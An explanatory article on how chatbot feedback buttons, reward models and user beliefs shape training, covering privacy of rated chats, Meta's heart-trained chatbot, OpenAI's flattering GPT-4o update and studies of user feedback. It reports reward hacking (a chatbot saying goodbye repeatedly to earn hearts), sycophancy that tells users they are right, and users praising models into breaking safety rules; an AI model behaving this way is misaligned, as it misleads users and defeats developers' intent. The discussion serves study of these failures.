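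The proofs are weak evidence for or against the model having learned from the drafts. OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge solved one with a force, and OpenAI argues that this difference supports its account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the approaches appeared different, but Buckmaster disputes this. A model that had learned a general strategy from the drafts could still have produced a different proof, and two teams that started from the same earlier research could arrive at similar ones.

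OpenAI's internal records would be much better evidence. The simplest are those for the accounts the pair used, which would show the account type, when training was on or off, and whether anyone had rated an answer. If OpenAI's rules excluded every session, and OpenAI followed them, the drafts couldn't have entered training through the usual path.

If some sessions were eligible, an investigator could search the training data for them, as with Orla Venn's locker code. Removing account names wouldn't prevent this, because an unpublished mathematical draft contains strings of symbols that probably appear nowhere else. The search would need to cover every version of the model that the agents used, as well as material derived from chats, such as rewritten questions, ratings, and text from older models that had trained on them. The dates on each dataset would show whether OpenAI's two-month claim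 was right.

Checking the rumour and the alleged lookup would require other records. Employees' messages from around 1 September would show what they had heard. Access logs would show whether anyone had opened the sessions, and the prompts and agents' messages would show when forcing first came up and who suggested it. OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see all its prompts. Those could help show whether staff had steered the agents, but not what was in the training data. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation into how OpenAI's work began.

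These records could more easily clear OpenAI than prove that it had benefited. A thorough search that found no drafts and nothing derived from them would settle the question about training. If the search found a draft, someone would still have to show that it made a difference. That would again mean training a second model without the draft, then giving both models several attempts at the problem to rule out luck. OpenAI's representatives said that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. At that price, ten attempts with each model would cost $300 million, not including the cost of training the second model.

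## What the feedback buttons do

Suppose the baker's chatbot lists wheat flour on a label for her barley loaf, and she presses thumbs-down without typing anything. The click probably won't correct the chatbot for her, though she may expect it to, the way skipping a song can change what a streaming service plays next. It doesn't change the model's weights, and unless the service adds her rating to the context window, the model writes the next label from the same text as before. Typing "it's barley" would help her much more. Even Cursor's Tab, which can retrain within hours on the suggestions that programmers accept, changes for all its users, not just the one who accepted a suggestion.

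Companies also handle ratings in ways that make a personal correction unlikely. Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* that it de-links feedback from the user's ID before using it and doesn't combine it with her other conversations. Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. After that, neither company can use the rating to fix the chatbot for the baker in particular. OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from late April 2025, that users would be able to give real-time feedback that directly influenced their own chats, which suggests that the thumbs didn't do this at the time.

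Users mostly have to guess what the buttons do. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 products that ask for feedback on AI output, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and found that unclear terminology was a common problem. In *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, o.auth worried that seeing the buttons in a ChatGPT Pro account meant OpenAI was training on the chats. Another user replied that the buttons stay visible when training is switched off. Pressing one, however, can allow a chat to be used for training even when the setting is off.

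### When a rating overrides an opt-out

If a user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. For example, a user might spend an hour asking ChatGPT about her own illness, then ask what to feed her dog and give that answer a thumbs-up. OpenAI may then train on the part about her illness too.

If a Gemini user has turned off "Keep activity" and sends feedback, Google collects all her chats from the last 24 hours, not only the one she rated, including any uploads and connected-app data in them. Specially trained staff review this material. Google normally keeps chats for 72 hours when "Keep activity" is off, but it keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years.

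When a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and says it may use the feedback to train its models. It applied the five-year period to feedback in the same autumn 2025 policy change that introduced its training setting. Anthropic describes feedback separately from that setting and doesn't make one depend on the other, so turning training off might not keep a rated chat out of training.

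| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini, with "Keep activity" off |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rating can release | The entire conversation | The entire conversation, with the user's style and preference settings | The last 24 hours of chats, with their uploads and connected-app data |
| Whether the company may train on it after an opt-out | Yes | Apparently yes | Yes |
| How long the company keeps it | OpenAI gives no separate period for rated chats | Up to five years | Up to three years, once reviewed |

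Google has a similar exception for Gemini Notebook, a tool for working with a user's own documents. According to Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, the company doesn't directly train its foundation models on what people put in their notebooks unless they give feedback. The feedback sent by clicking a thumbs button can include the uploaded documents as well as the conversation about them.

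On work accounts, the effect of rating an answer depends on the provider. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' chats by default, but an employee who rates an answer may make that chat available for training, according to Anthropic's commercial version of *Is my data used for model training?*. The organisation can prevent this by switching off a setting called "Rate chats". In OpenAI's Playground, where developers try out its models, a thumbs-down lets them share the conversation up to that point, but the button appears only if their organisation has enabled it. Google says it won't have people review Gemini Notebook content from Workspace accounts or train models on it, even when someone rates it.

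The companies have a reasonable argument for collecting the conversation, since an engineer can't tell from a thumbs-down alone what went wrong. But pressing a feedback button takes much less thought than changing a privacy setting. Someone who wants to report a bad answer without releasing private details can ask the question again in a new chat, leave the details out, and rate the answer there. A Gemini user with "Keep activity" off would also need to wait until the private chat was more than a day old before rating the answer.

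### Ratings that never reach the weights

A rating can affect which version of a chatbot other people get, even if no model trains on it. Before a company releases a new version, it often runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company compares the versions' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, people's choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. A new version that people rate highly has a better chance of replacing the old one for everybody.

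A thumbs-down can also serve as a bug report. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that engineers struggled to find the causes, partly because privacy controls limit their access to chats, especially ones that users haven't reported as feedback. A rated chat gives them an example to examine. Anthropic fixed the faults by changing its servers and software, so Claude improved for everyone without learning from the people who complained. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another month of complaints to three changes in the company's coding tool and related products.

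Prompts where users flag mistakes can become test questions for later models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that, on de-identified prompts where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's. If GPT-5.2 had made many of the flagged errors, the comparison would favour the newer model, because a test built from one model's mistakes is unusually hard for that model. A company also has a reason to keep such prompts out of training, since a model trained on them will get a misleadingly good score on the test.

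Ratings can also draw a reviewer's attention to a poor answer. Google's reviewers suggest better responses, which the company uses to improve its models. When a reviewer does this, the suggested response probably contributes more to the model's training than the user's rating does.

### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Some of the people interviewed about ChatGPT in 2023 thought that it learned only whether users were satisfied. Reward modelling is the part of the process that comes closest to this. The usual method starts with two answers to the same question, A and B. A person picks one, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the gap between the scores predicts the choice:

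$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The predicted chance that people prefer A is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point more, and 95% if A scores three points more. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as 102 and 101.

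Suppose the reward model gives a chatty label for the Harbour Loaf a score of 2 and a plain label a score of 1, but the baker picks the plain label. Those scores imply a 27% chance of that choice, so the model's error is −log 0.27, or about 1.3. Training then raises the plain label's score slightly and lowers the other. After training on many thousands of choices by many people, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

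Developers then use those scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make it more likely to write the kind of answer that scored well.

A single thumbs-up is harder to use because there is no second answer. A developer can train a reward model to predict the chance p that an answer gets a thumbs-up, with an error of −log p if it does and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. But people's ratings depend on more than the quality of the answer. They may reward a birthday poem more readily than help with a tax form, however good the tax help is. If an answer's score is its quality q plus an amount t for the topic, a paired choice removes the topic:

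$$(q_A+t)-(q_B+t)=q_A-q_B$$

A single rating of a poem mixes approval of that poem with approval of poems in general, and the reward model has to learn from other examples how much of the rating comes from each.

People still tend to favour agreement when they compare two answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a human preference dataset published by Anthropic. A match with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. All else being equal, people also preferred more truthful answers.

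Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections did much better when they came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions, the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers chose each agreeable answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Claude 2 is also long out of date. But people sometimes choose the answer that tells them they are right, and any company that trains on preferences has to deal with that.

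### What hearts did to Meta's chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's attempt to train a chatbot on the hearts that users can add to a Meta AI reply by holding a finger on it. Only about 0.1% of replies got one. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. When the share of replies a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher.

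They trained a reward model on a million replies. Replies that users had hearted made up 10% of the set, a hundred times their natural rate, so that the model would have enough examples of them. Every other reply counted as not loved, even if the user was happy with it but didn't react.

This reward model predicted the change in hearts in live tests well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, that change had a correlation of 0.95 with the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Meta could therefore use hearts users had already given to decide whether to release a new version.

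Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot. All had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

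The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a higher score without doing what its developers wanted. People often left a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes generated repeated goodbyes to a user who was typing gibberish. Replies from both versions trained on hearts also contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's.

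The chatbot also became more cheerful in general and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people tend not to like being refused, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. The users who left hearts had not asked Meta for a chatbot that refused less or said goodbye more often.

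### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI already combined several rewards in training, including ones for answers that were correct, safe or liked by users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data.

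OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads with every chat, to quickly reduce the problem without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

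The update had generally done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of people who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while but had no test for it in its release process. It released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' impressions, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

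The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI judged A/B tests partly by thumbs clicks, which had also helped to train the update. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, the training will encourage flattery, and the flattery will then improve the test results.

It isn't clear how much of the problem came from the thumbs. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem together, by weakening the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Isolating the effect of the thumbs would require training a version of the update with every change except the thumbs reward, and OpenAI doesn't report such a test in either of its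 accounts.

It is also unclear how long OpenAI has used thumbs data this way. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be doing so for the first time, after collecting the data for a couple of years. In its first account, though, OpenAI described thumbs as one of the signals it used to teach its models, as if this were routine. It may have used the ratings differently before, so a click in 2023 could have had less influence than the same click in 2025, or none.

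After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B test looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 System Card* describes significant advances in minimising sycophancy. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, gives OpenAI's figures. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. Early measurements from real use showed a drop of 69% for free users and 75% for subscribers. These figures don't show how much was due to a change in how OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

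### How a small change in weight can change the answer

A simple example shows how a reward that is usually helpful can produce flattery. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the chatbot could reply in two ways:

| | Main reward | Thumbs reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer, which points out the flaws | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Flattering answer, which praises the plan | 0.8 | 0.9 |

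The company multiplies the thumbs reward by a weight w and adds it to the main reward. The flattering answer gets the higher total when

$$0.8+0.9w>1.0+0.3w$$

or when w is more than 1/3. At a weight of 0.3, the accurate answer still wins by 1.09 to 1.07. At 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 1.16 to 1.12. The people rating the answers haven't changed their behaviour at all, but training now pushes the model in the opposite direction.

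The same thing can happen if the company keeps the thumbs weight w fixed and weakens the main reward. If it halves the main reward, the two answers score 0.5 and 0.4 on that part, and the flattering one wins once w exceeds 1/6. At a weight of 0.25, which was safe before, the flattering answer would now win. This is one way in which changes could look harmless in separate tests but cause trouble together, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o.

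Real training is more complicated because it involves many kinds of question, and the weight needed to change the outcome will differ between them. Meta's version also gave each reward its own set of prompts instead of adding the scores for every answer. But its results were similar, and putting more weight on hearts led to more hearts and less helpful answers.

### Why one click does so little

Suppose the thumbs reward in this example is the share of people who press thumbs-up, and each kind of answer has 100,000 ratings. At a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer's thumbs reward would have to rise from 0.9 to about 0.97 to tie with the accurate one. About 6,700 people would have to change their thumbs-down to a thumbs-up, and each change would raise the reward by 0.00001.

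Meta's figures lead to a similar conclusion. A million replies get about 1,000 hearts, and that total typically varies by about 32 by chance. The version with a small weight on hearts got roughly 97 more hearts per million replies. Han and colleagues could only just distinguish that increase from chance, and they couldn't have detected the effect of a single heart.

When many people rate answers, their individual quirks tend to cancel out, leaving the preferences that many of them share. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had each rated one answer, OpenAI would have received 5 million ratings in a week. With that many, chance would typically shift the overall approval rate by only about 0.02 percentage points. A reward model could therefore pick up even a slight tendency among users to approve of flattery, and training could then make the chatbot more flattering, even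 to people who have never pressed either button.

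## How users' beliefs affect the quality of feedback data

A reward model can learn only from the judgements that people choose to give. Someone who thinks a thumbs-down does nothing has little reason to press it, and someone who thinks it trains her own copy of ChatGPT may press it to express a taste, even when the answer is correct. Such beliefs could distort feedback data, but the evidence that they do is mostly indirect, and the best experiment on the question involved a music player rather than a chatbot.

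### Who rates answers

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT launched. Of these, 400 had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 331 had said whether a regenerated answer was better than the original, and 152 had written a comment. 84% had given feedback in at least one of these ways.

That percentage doesn't measure how common feedback is, because the researchers sought people who had given it. They advertised on social media and on forums for AI enthusiasts. They also used Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, where they first asked candidates whether they used chatbots and had submitted feedback. The participants were unusually keen to give feedback. More than half of those who had used the thumbs said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT, whereas hearts on Meta AI's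 replies were very rare.

The survey is more useful on why people write comments. Respondents could pick several motives and then a main one, which counted double. "To contribute to AI development" came first with 159 points, compared with 94 for comments about a particular use, 74 for bug reports, 73 for suggestions for new features and 32 for social or ethical concerns. The list had no option for improving one's own ChatGPT, so the survey could easily have missed people who were trying to train a personal copy.

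Only 17 of the 152 people who had written comments had heard back from OpenAI. Forty-four agreed that the company had addressed their reasons for writing, 36 disagreed, and 72 neither agreed nor disagreed. This doesn't seem to have discouraged many people, since 79% of all respondents said they were likely to give feedback in future. But people who had given up on feedback were less likely to be in the sample.

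Of the respondents who had never given feedback, 78 explained why. The most common reason, given by 27, was not knowing they could. Another 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one was dissatisfied but doubted that feedback would lead to improvements. So few people may withhold feedback because they think it has no effect, although some of the 21 could have lacked interest for that reason.

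Daily users were more likely to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to write comments, but both associations were weak. If these groups also have unusual tastes, a model trained on their feedback will pick up some of those tastes.

### How a few ratings can mislead

Suppose a chatbot gives 800 good answers and 200 bad ones. Users rate 1% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, and they always judge correctly. The company gets 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, so 71% of the ratings are negative even though only 20% of the answers were bad.

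If b is the share of answers that are bad, and users rate bad answers at a rate r_b and good ones at a rate r_g, the negative share of the ratings is

$$\frac{b\,r_b}{b\,r_b+(1-b)\,r_g}=\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.01}\approx0.71$$

A company that knew both rates could work backwards to the true figure. To find those rates, it would have to check a random sample of answers itself, including ones that nobody had rated.

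Biased ratings can still show that a chatbot has improved, as long as people's rating habits stay the same. The trouble is that beliefs can change those habits:

| What changes | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| The chatbot gives only 100 bad answers in 1,000 | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| Users come to think approval teaches the chatbot, and rate 4% of good answers | 32 | 20 | 38% |
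| Half of the people who rate decide it is pointless | 4 | 10 | 71% |

A popular video about how chatbots learn from praise could change users' feedback in a way that looks like a bigger improvement than halving the number of bad answers. An A/B test gives some protection, because users of both versions will have seen the video. It gives much less if the new version comes with a new explanation of what the feedback buttons do.

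The last row applies only if the people who stop rating are much like those who continue. The company then gets fewer ratings, but in the same proportions. If the doubters are mostly programmers who can spot subtle bugs, the company also loses the ratings that would have revealed those bugs.

### What people may be trying to do with a rating

In a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback. Most of the other 32 didn't explain what happened to feedback, including whether it would change the model for everyone or only adjust the product for the person who gave it. Nearly all of the 32 asked for negative feedback, but they asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail, which would make the ratings even more lopsided.

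The researchers also interviewed 13 eBay users, who imagined a problem with one of the site's AI features and tried to report it with a prototype form. Some doubted that anyone would read their feedback or fix the problem. The form listed faults specific to AI, and participants said this made them more confident that the company would pay attention.

Some of the 13 participants saw the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as a simple vote, and at first didn't use them when a problem seemed serious or technical. They looked for a way to report the problem instead, and some expected or wanted to tell the chatbot itself. If people generally do this, the data from these buttons will include many ratings of dull answers and too few of dangerous ones. Participants also disagreed about whether they were rating the latest answer or the whole feature.

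Users who believe they have a personal copy of the chatbot, like the woman who wouldn't share her ChatGPT account, would cause a different problem. Suppose a vegan with this belief asks for a pasta recipe and gets a good one with bacon. A thumbs-down makes sense if only her copy will learn from it, but if the company pools ratings, she has marked a good recipe as bad in the shared data.

The feedback that people type into their chats is often personal in this way. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to sort complaints and corrections from real conversations. The model classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. A human annotator checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86%. The users may not have believed in a personal copy, since stating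 a preference is a sensible way to get a better reply. But a company that treated all these messages as judgments of quality would misread about half of them.

Some people also use praise to steer a chatbot. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares WildChat with LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where people test models against each other. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it for complying, to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, praise tended to follow the best prompts, so the same praise could mean quite different things in the two datasets.

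The rule-breakers may not have expected to change the model permanently. Praise stays in the context window, so it could make the next harmful answer more likely without any training. But a company that trained on the praise would reward the harmful answers whatever the rule-breakers believed.

Someone who thinks a chatbot learns as it talks has a good reason to type a correction and ignore the feedback buttons. In just over 100 conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was positive. A company that counts only clicks will miss this typed feedback. If a user types a correction, gets a better answer and gives that one a thumbs-up, the company may record only positive feedback for a conversation in which the user had to correct the chatbot.

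Finding typed feedback automatically is hard. When Liu and colleagues had a language model label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Their comparison of prompts relied on this method, so the differences between the two sites are less certain than they look.

### What happened when researchers changed people's beliefs

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player to test whether people behave differently depending on what they think an algorithm learns from. They recruited 750 people and analysed results from 657. Each participant listened to songs for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them. The player chose the songs at random, so nothing participants did affected what they heard next.

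Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long people listened. A third group received no explanation. Participants in the likes group rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the listening-time group. After adjusting for behaviour in the first session, the likes group gave 2.9 more ratings than the group with no explanation, and the listening-time group gave 3.0 fewer. The listening-time instructions didn't mention likes, so participants apparently worked out for themselves that rating songs had become less useful.

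The researchers also led half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, while the rest thought the study was about the general public's taste. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings, skipped more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some immediate enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster.

If people were rating strategically, being told what the algorithm learned from should have made the most difference to those who expected recommendations. The researchers were surprised that it made about the same difference to those who didn't. Some participants may have done what they thought the instructions were asking for. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the results, because expecting recommendations also changed behaviour that the instructions never mentioned, such as clicks on the player's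 other controls.

Some participants described similar tactics outside the experiment, such as ignoring songs they liked so that a service wouldn't play too many like them. The researchers estimated that 47% did such things, but they had ChatGPT classify the answers, and its results varied a lot between sessions. During the study, one participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk, so the rating reflected what they wanted to hear next rather than what they thought of the song.

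*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) uses a simplified mathematical model to study how such behaviour affects a platform. While the platform keeps the same algorithm, strategic users never leave it worse off than naive ones. But data from strategic users can't reliably predict what would happen under a different algorithm, because users would adapt to that one too. For example, the participant who upvoted Blink-182 would not upvote the song if the service let her ask for punk directly.

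The music experiment makes it plausible that chatbot users would also rate more or less depending on what they think a rating does, though the size of the effect may differ. A listener's likes can noticeably change her own recommendations, whereas a thumbs-up has almost no effect on the user's own chats. Users who know this have less reason to rate strategically than the listener does. Users who believe they have their own copy of the chatbot, which learns from their ratings, have about as much reason as she does. Chatbot users can also type what they want instead of trying to get it through ratings.

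The experiment also measured how many ratings participants gave, but not how honest those ratings were. Participants who gave twice as many ratings may have supplied twice as much good information.

### Whether feedback helps to train a model

Liu and colleagues tested whether typed complaints could improve a model. They took answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write replacements. In one version it saw the complaint, and in the other it saw only the original question. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of replacements and compared them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder ones:

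| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved scores in three of the four comparisons on the easier test and lowered them in all four on the harder one. Vicuna's WildBench score even fell below the 26.0 it had before any of this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the complaints trained the models to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the instructions are already clear. For example, a model trained on the vegan's original question with a vegan recipe as the answer could learn to leave out the bacon for people who never mentioned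 being vegan.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think researchers have underrated feedback because the AI judges that score the results are biased against it. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about maths and code, and asked models to revise the answers with and without feedback. A large model fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. A small one fixed 42.7% without it and 77.9% with it. Saying only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down does, gave about a third of the benefit of explaining how to fix it.

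They then used an AI judge to compare the two revisions in cases where only the one with feedback had fixed the planted error. The judge picked the correct revision 54.6% of the time for the large model and 80.9% for the small one. In the remaining cases, it called a tie or picked the revision that was still wrong. Without feedback, the models changed style more and content less, and the style changes seem to have influenced the judge's choices.

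This is good evidence that AI judges can miss real corrections, but it doesn't overturn Liu and colleagues' result, because the models were given the feedback while revising their answers, not trained on it. Biased judging also doesn't easily explain why Liu and colleagues' judge, GPT-4, usually favoured the models trained on complaints on the easier test. The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model, but an AI decided which problems counted as fixed, and its decisions agreed with a human's only slightly better than chance.

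A newer training method gets more out of the same kind of data. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use a user's next message to work out which parts of the previous answer were at fault. If x is the conversation so far, yᵢ is a token in the model's answer and o is the user's next message, the method gives that token a score of

$$A_i=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{p_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

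where y with the subscript "<i" means the part of the answer before that token. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she wanted only one word. The model then recalculates the probability of its own answer with the complaint in view. If the probability of the comma after "YES" drops from 0.6 to 0.03, the comma scores about −3, and training makes the model less likely to carry on past "YES" next time. If the user changes the subject instead, the scores stay close to zero and the model learns little.

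Feedback from ordinary chats can help train a model, but it helps more when someone first picks out the conversations that show signs of it. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected this way. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. When the model was trained on 14,000 random conversations instead, the gains were about half as large, and its score on hard maths and coding prompts dropped slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4.

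The same method can train a personal copy. In one test, another language model played a user who liked short, casual answers. After a small model had trained on only 50 exchanges, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the model adapted. This is close to what people who believe in a personal copy imagine. But simulated users express their preferences consistently, while real users may be mistaken, joking or trying to get around a safety rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish good-faith feedback from hostile feedback, and that users could end up rewarding evasive or misleading answers. For example, someone who wrongly insists that her loaf contains wheat, and cheers up when the chatbot gives in, could teach it to give in sooner.

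### How to test the link directly

None of these studies measured both what chatbot users believed about learning and how accurate their feedback was. An experiment could do this by adapting the music-player design. Each participant would put the same 30 questions to a chatbot and get answers that experts had checked in advance, 24 good and six containing errors. The researchers would randomly assign participants to one of four explanations:

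- The company stores ratings but doesn't use them.
- A rating adjusts only the participant's own chatbot.
- Everyone's ratings together help to train a later version.
- No explanation.

The researchers could avoid lying to participants by making each explanation true after the session. They would also need to ask participants afterwards what they had believed, since some would ignore or distrust the explanation.

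The study would mainly measure how many good and bad answers each group rated, and how often the ratings were right. A few of the good answers should be in a style that the participant earlier said she disliked. If believing in a personal copy makes people rate by taste, the second group should give these answers more thumbs-down than the third. The researchers should also count typed corrections, because one group might click less and type more.

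The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose people normally rate 10% of bad answers and one explanation raises this to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would need to see about 1,800 bad answers, or 300 participants with six each. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.3% for good answers would take about 20,000 good answers per group, or more than 800 participants. The required numbers would be higher in practice because some people rate nearly everything and others never rate.

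A chatbot company could run a more realistic version by randomly assigning users to see different truthful explanations beside the buttons. It would have plenty of participants, but reviewers would need to check a random sample of answers, including unrated ones, to find out which were good.

In either version, the researchers could train one reward model per group, using the same number of ratings for each, and test how often each model scores a correct answer above a flawed one. If all the models did equally well, users' beliefs would affect how much feedback a company gets but not how much it can learn from each rating.

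## What users expect of opt-outs and deletion, and what they disclose

Many users seem to expect that opting out or deleting their chats will remove what a model has already learned from those chats. Neither does, but users who think they can take back what they tell a chatbot have less reason to withhold information.

### What 211 British users expected

In *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 adults in the UK who used chatbots at least once a month. They didn't mention privacy when recruiting, to avoid skewing the sample. Participants saw the settings page of ConvoGenie, an invented chatbot with design elements from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers explained model training at the start because some people in a trial run hadn't heard of it.

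They asked what participants would expect if they switched off a setting called "Chat history and training":

| Expectation | Participants |
|---|---|
| The company won't train on my data in future, but the model keeps the patterns it has learned from it | 114 (54%) |
| The company won't train on my data in future, and the model loses those patterns | 76 (36%) |
| The company will carry on training on my data | 21 (10%) |

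The first answer matches what the major chatbot companies offer. The setting's name may have misled some of the 36%, because it covered both chat history and training. OpenAI once linked the two in the same way, and someone could reasonably expect switching off chat history to erase something. The 21 people who thought the company would carry on may have understood the setting but not believed it.

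Malki and colleagues then asked when various things would happen if the participant chose "Delete all chats" or "Delete account":

| When it would happen | Chat history permanently deleted ("Delete all chats") | Learned patterns removed from the model ("Delete all chats") | Learned patterns removed from the model ("Delete account") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 76.4% | 31.8% | 33.1% |
| Within days | 11.8% | 11.4% | 12.8% |
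| Within weeks, months or years | 6.6% | 9.4% | 8.1% |
| Never | 5.2% | 47.4% | 46.0% |

Fifty-three percent expected that deleting their chats would eventually remove what the model had learned from them, and 54% expected the same of deleting their account. Both figures are well above the 36% for opting out, perhaps because "delete" sounds more final.

Participants may not hold these beliefs firmly. Later in the same survey, 98% said information could remain in a model after someone had deleted the original, so at least half the sample must have given both this answer and the earlier one. A person could consistently give both by thinking that ConvoGenie's button works and another company's doesn't. But participants had to choose a time for every outcome, so anyone who had never thought about patterns in a model had to guess.

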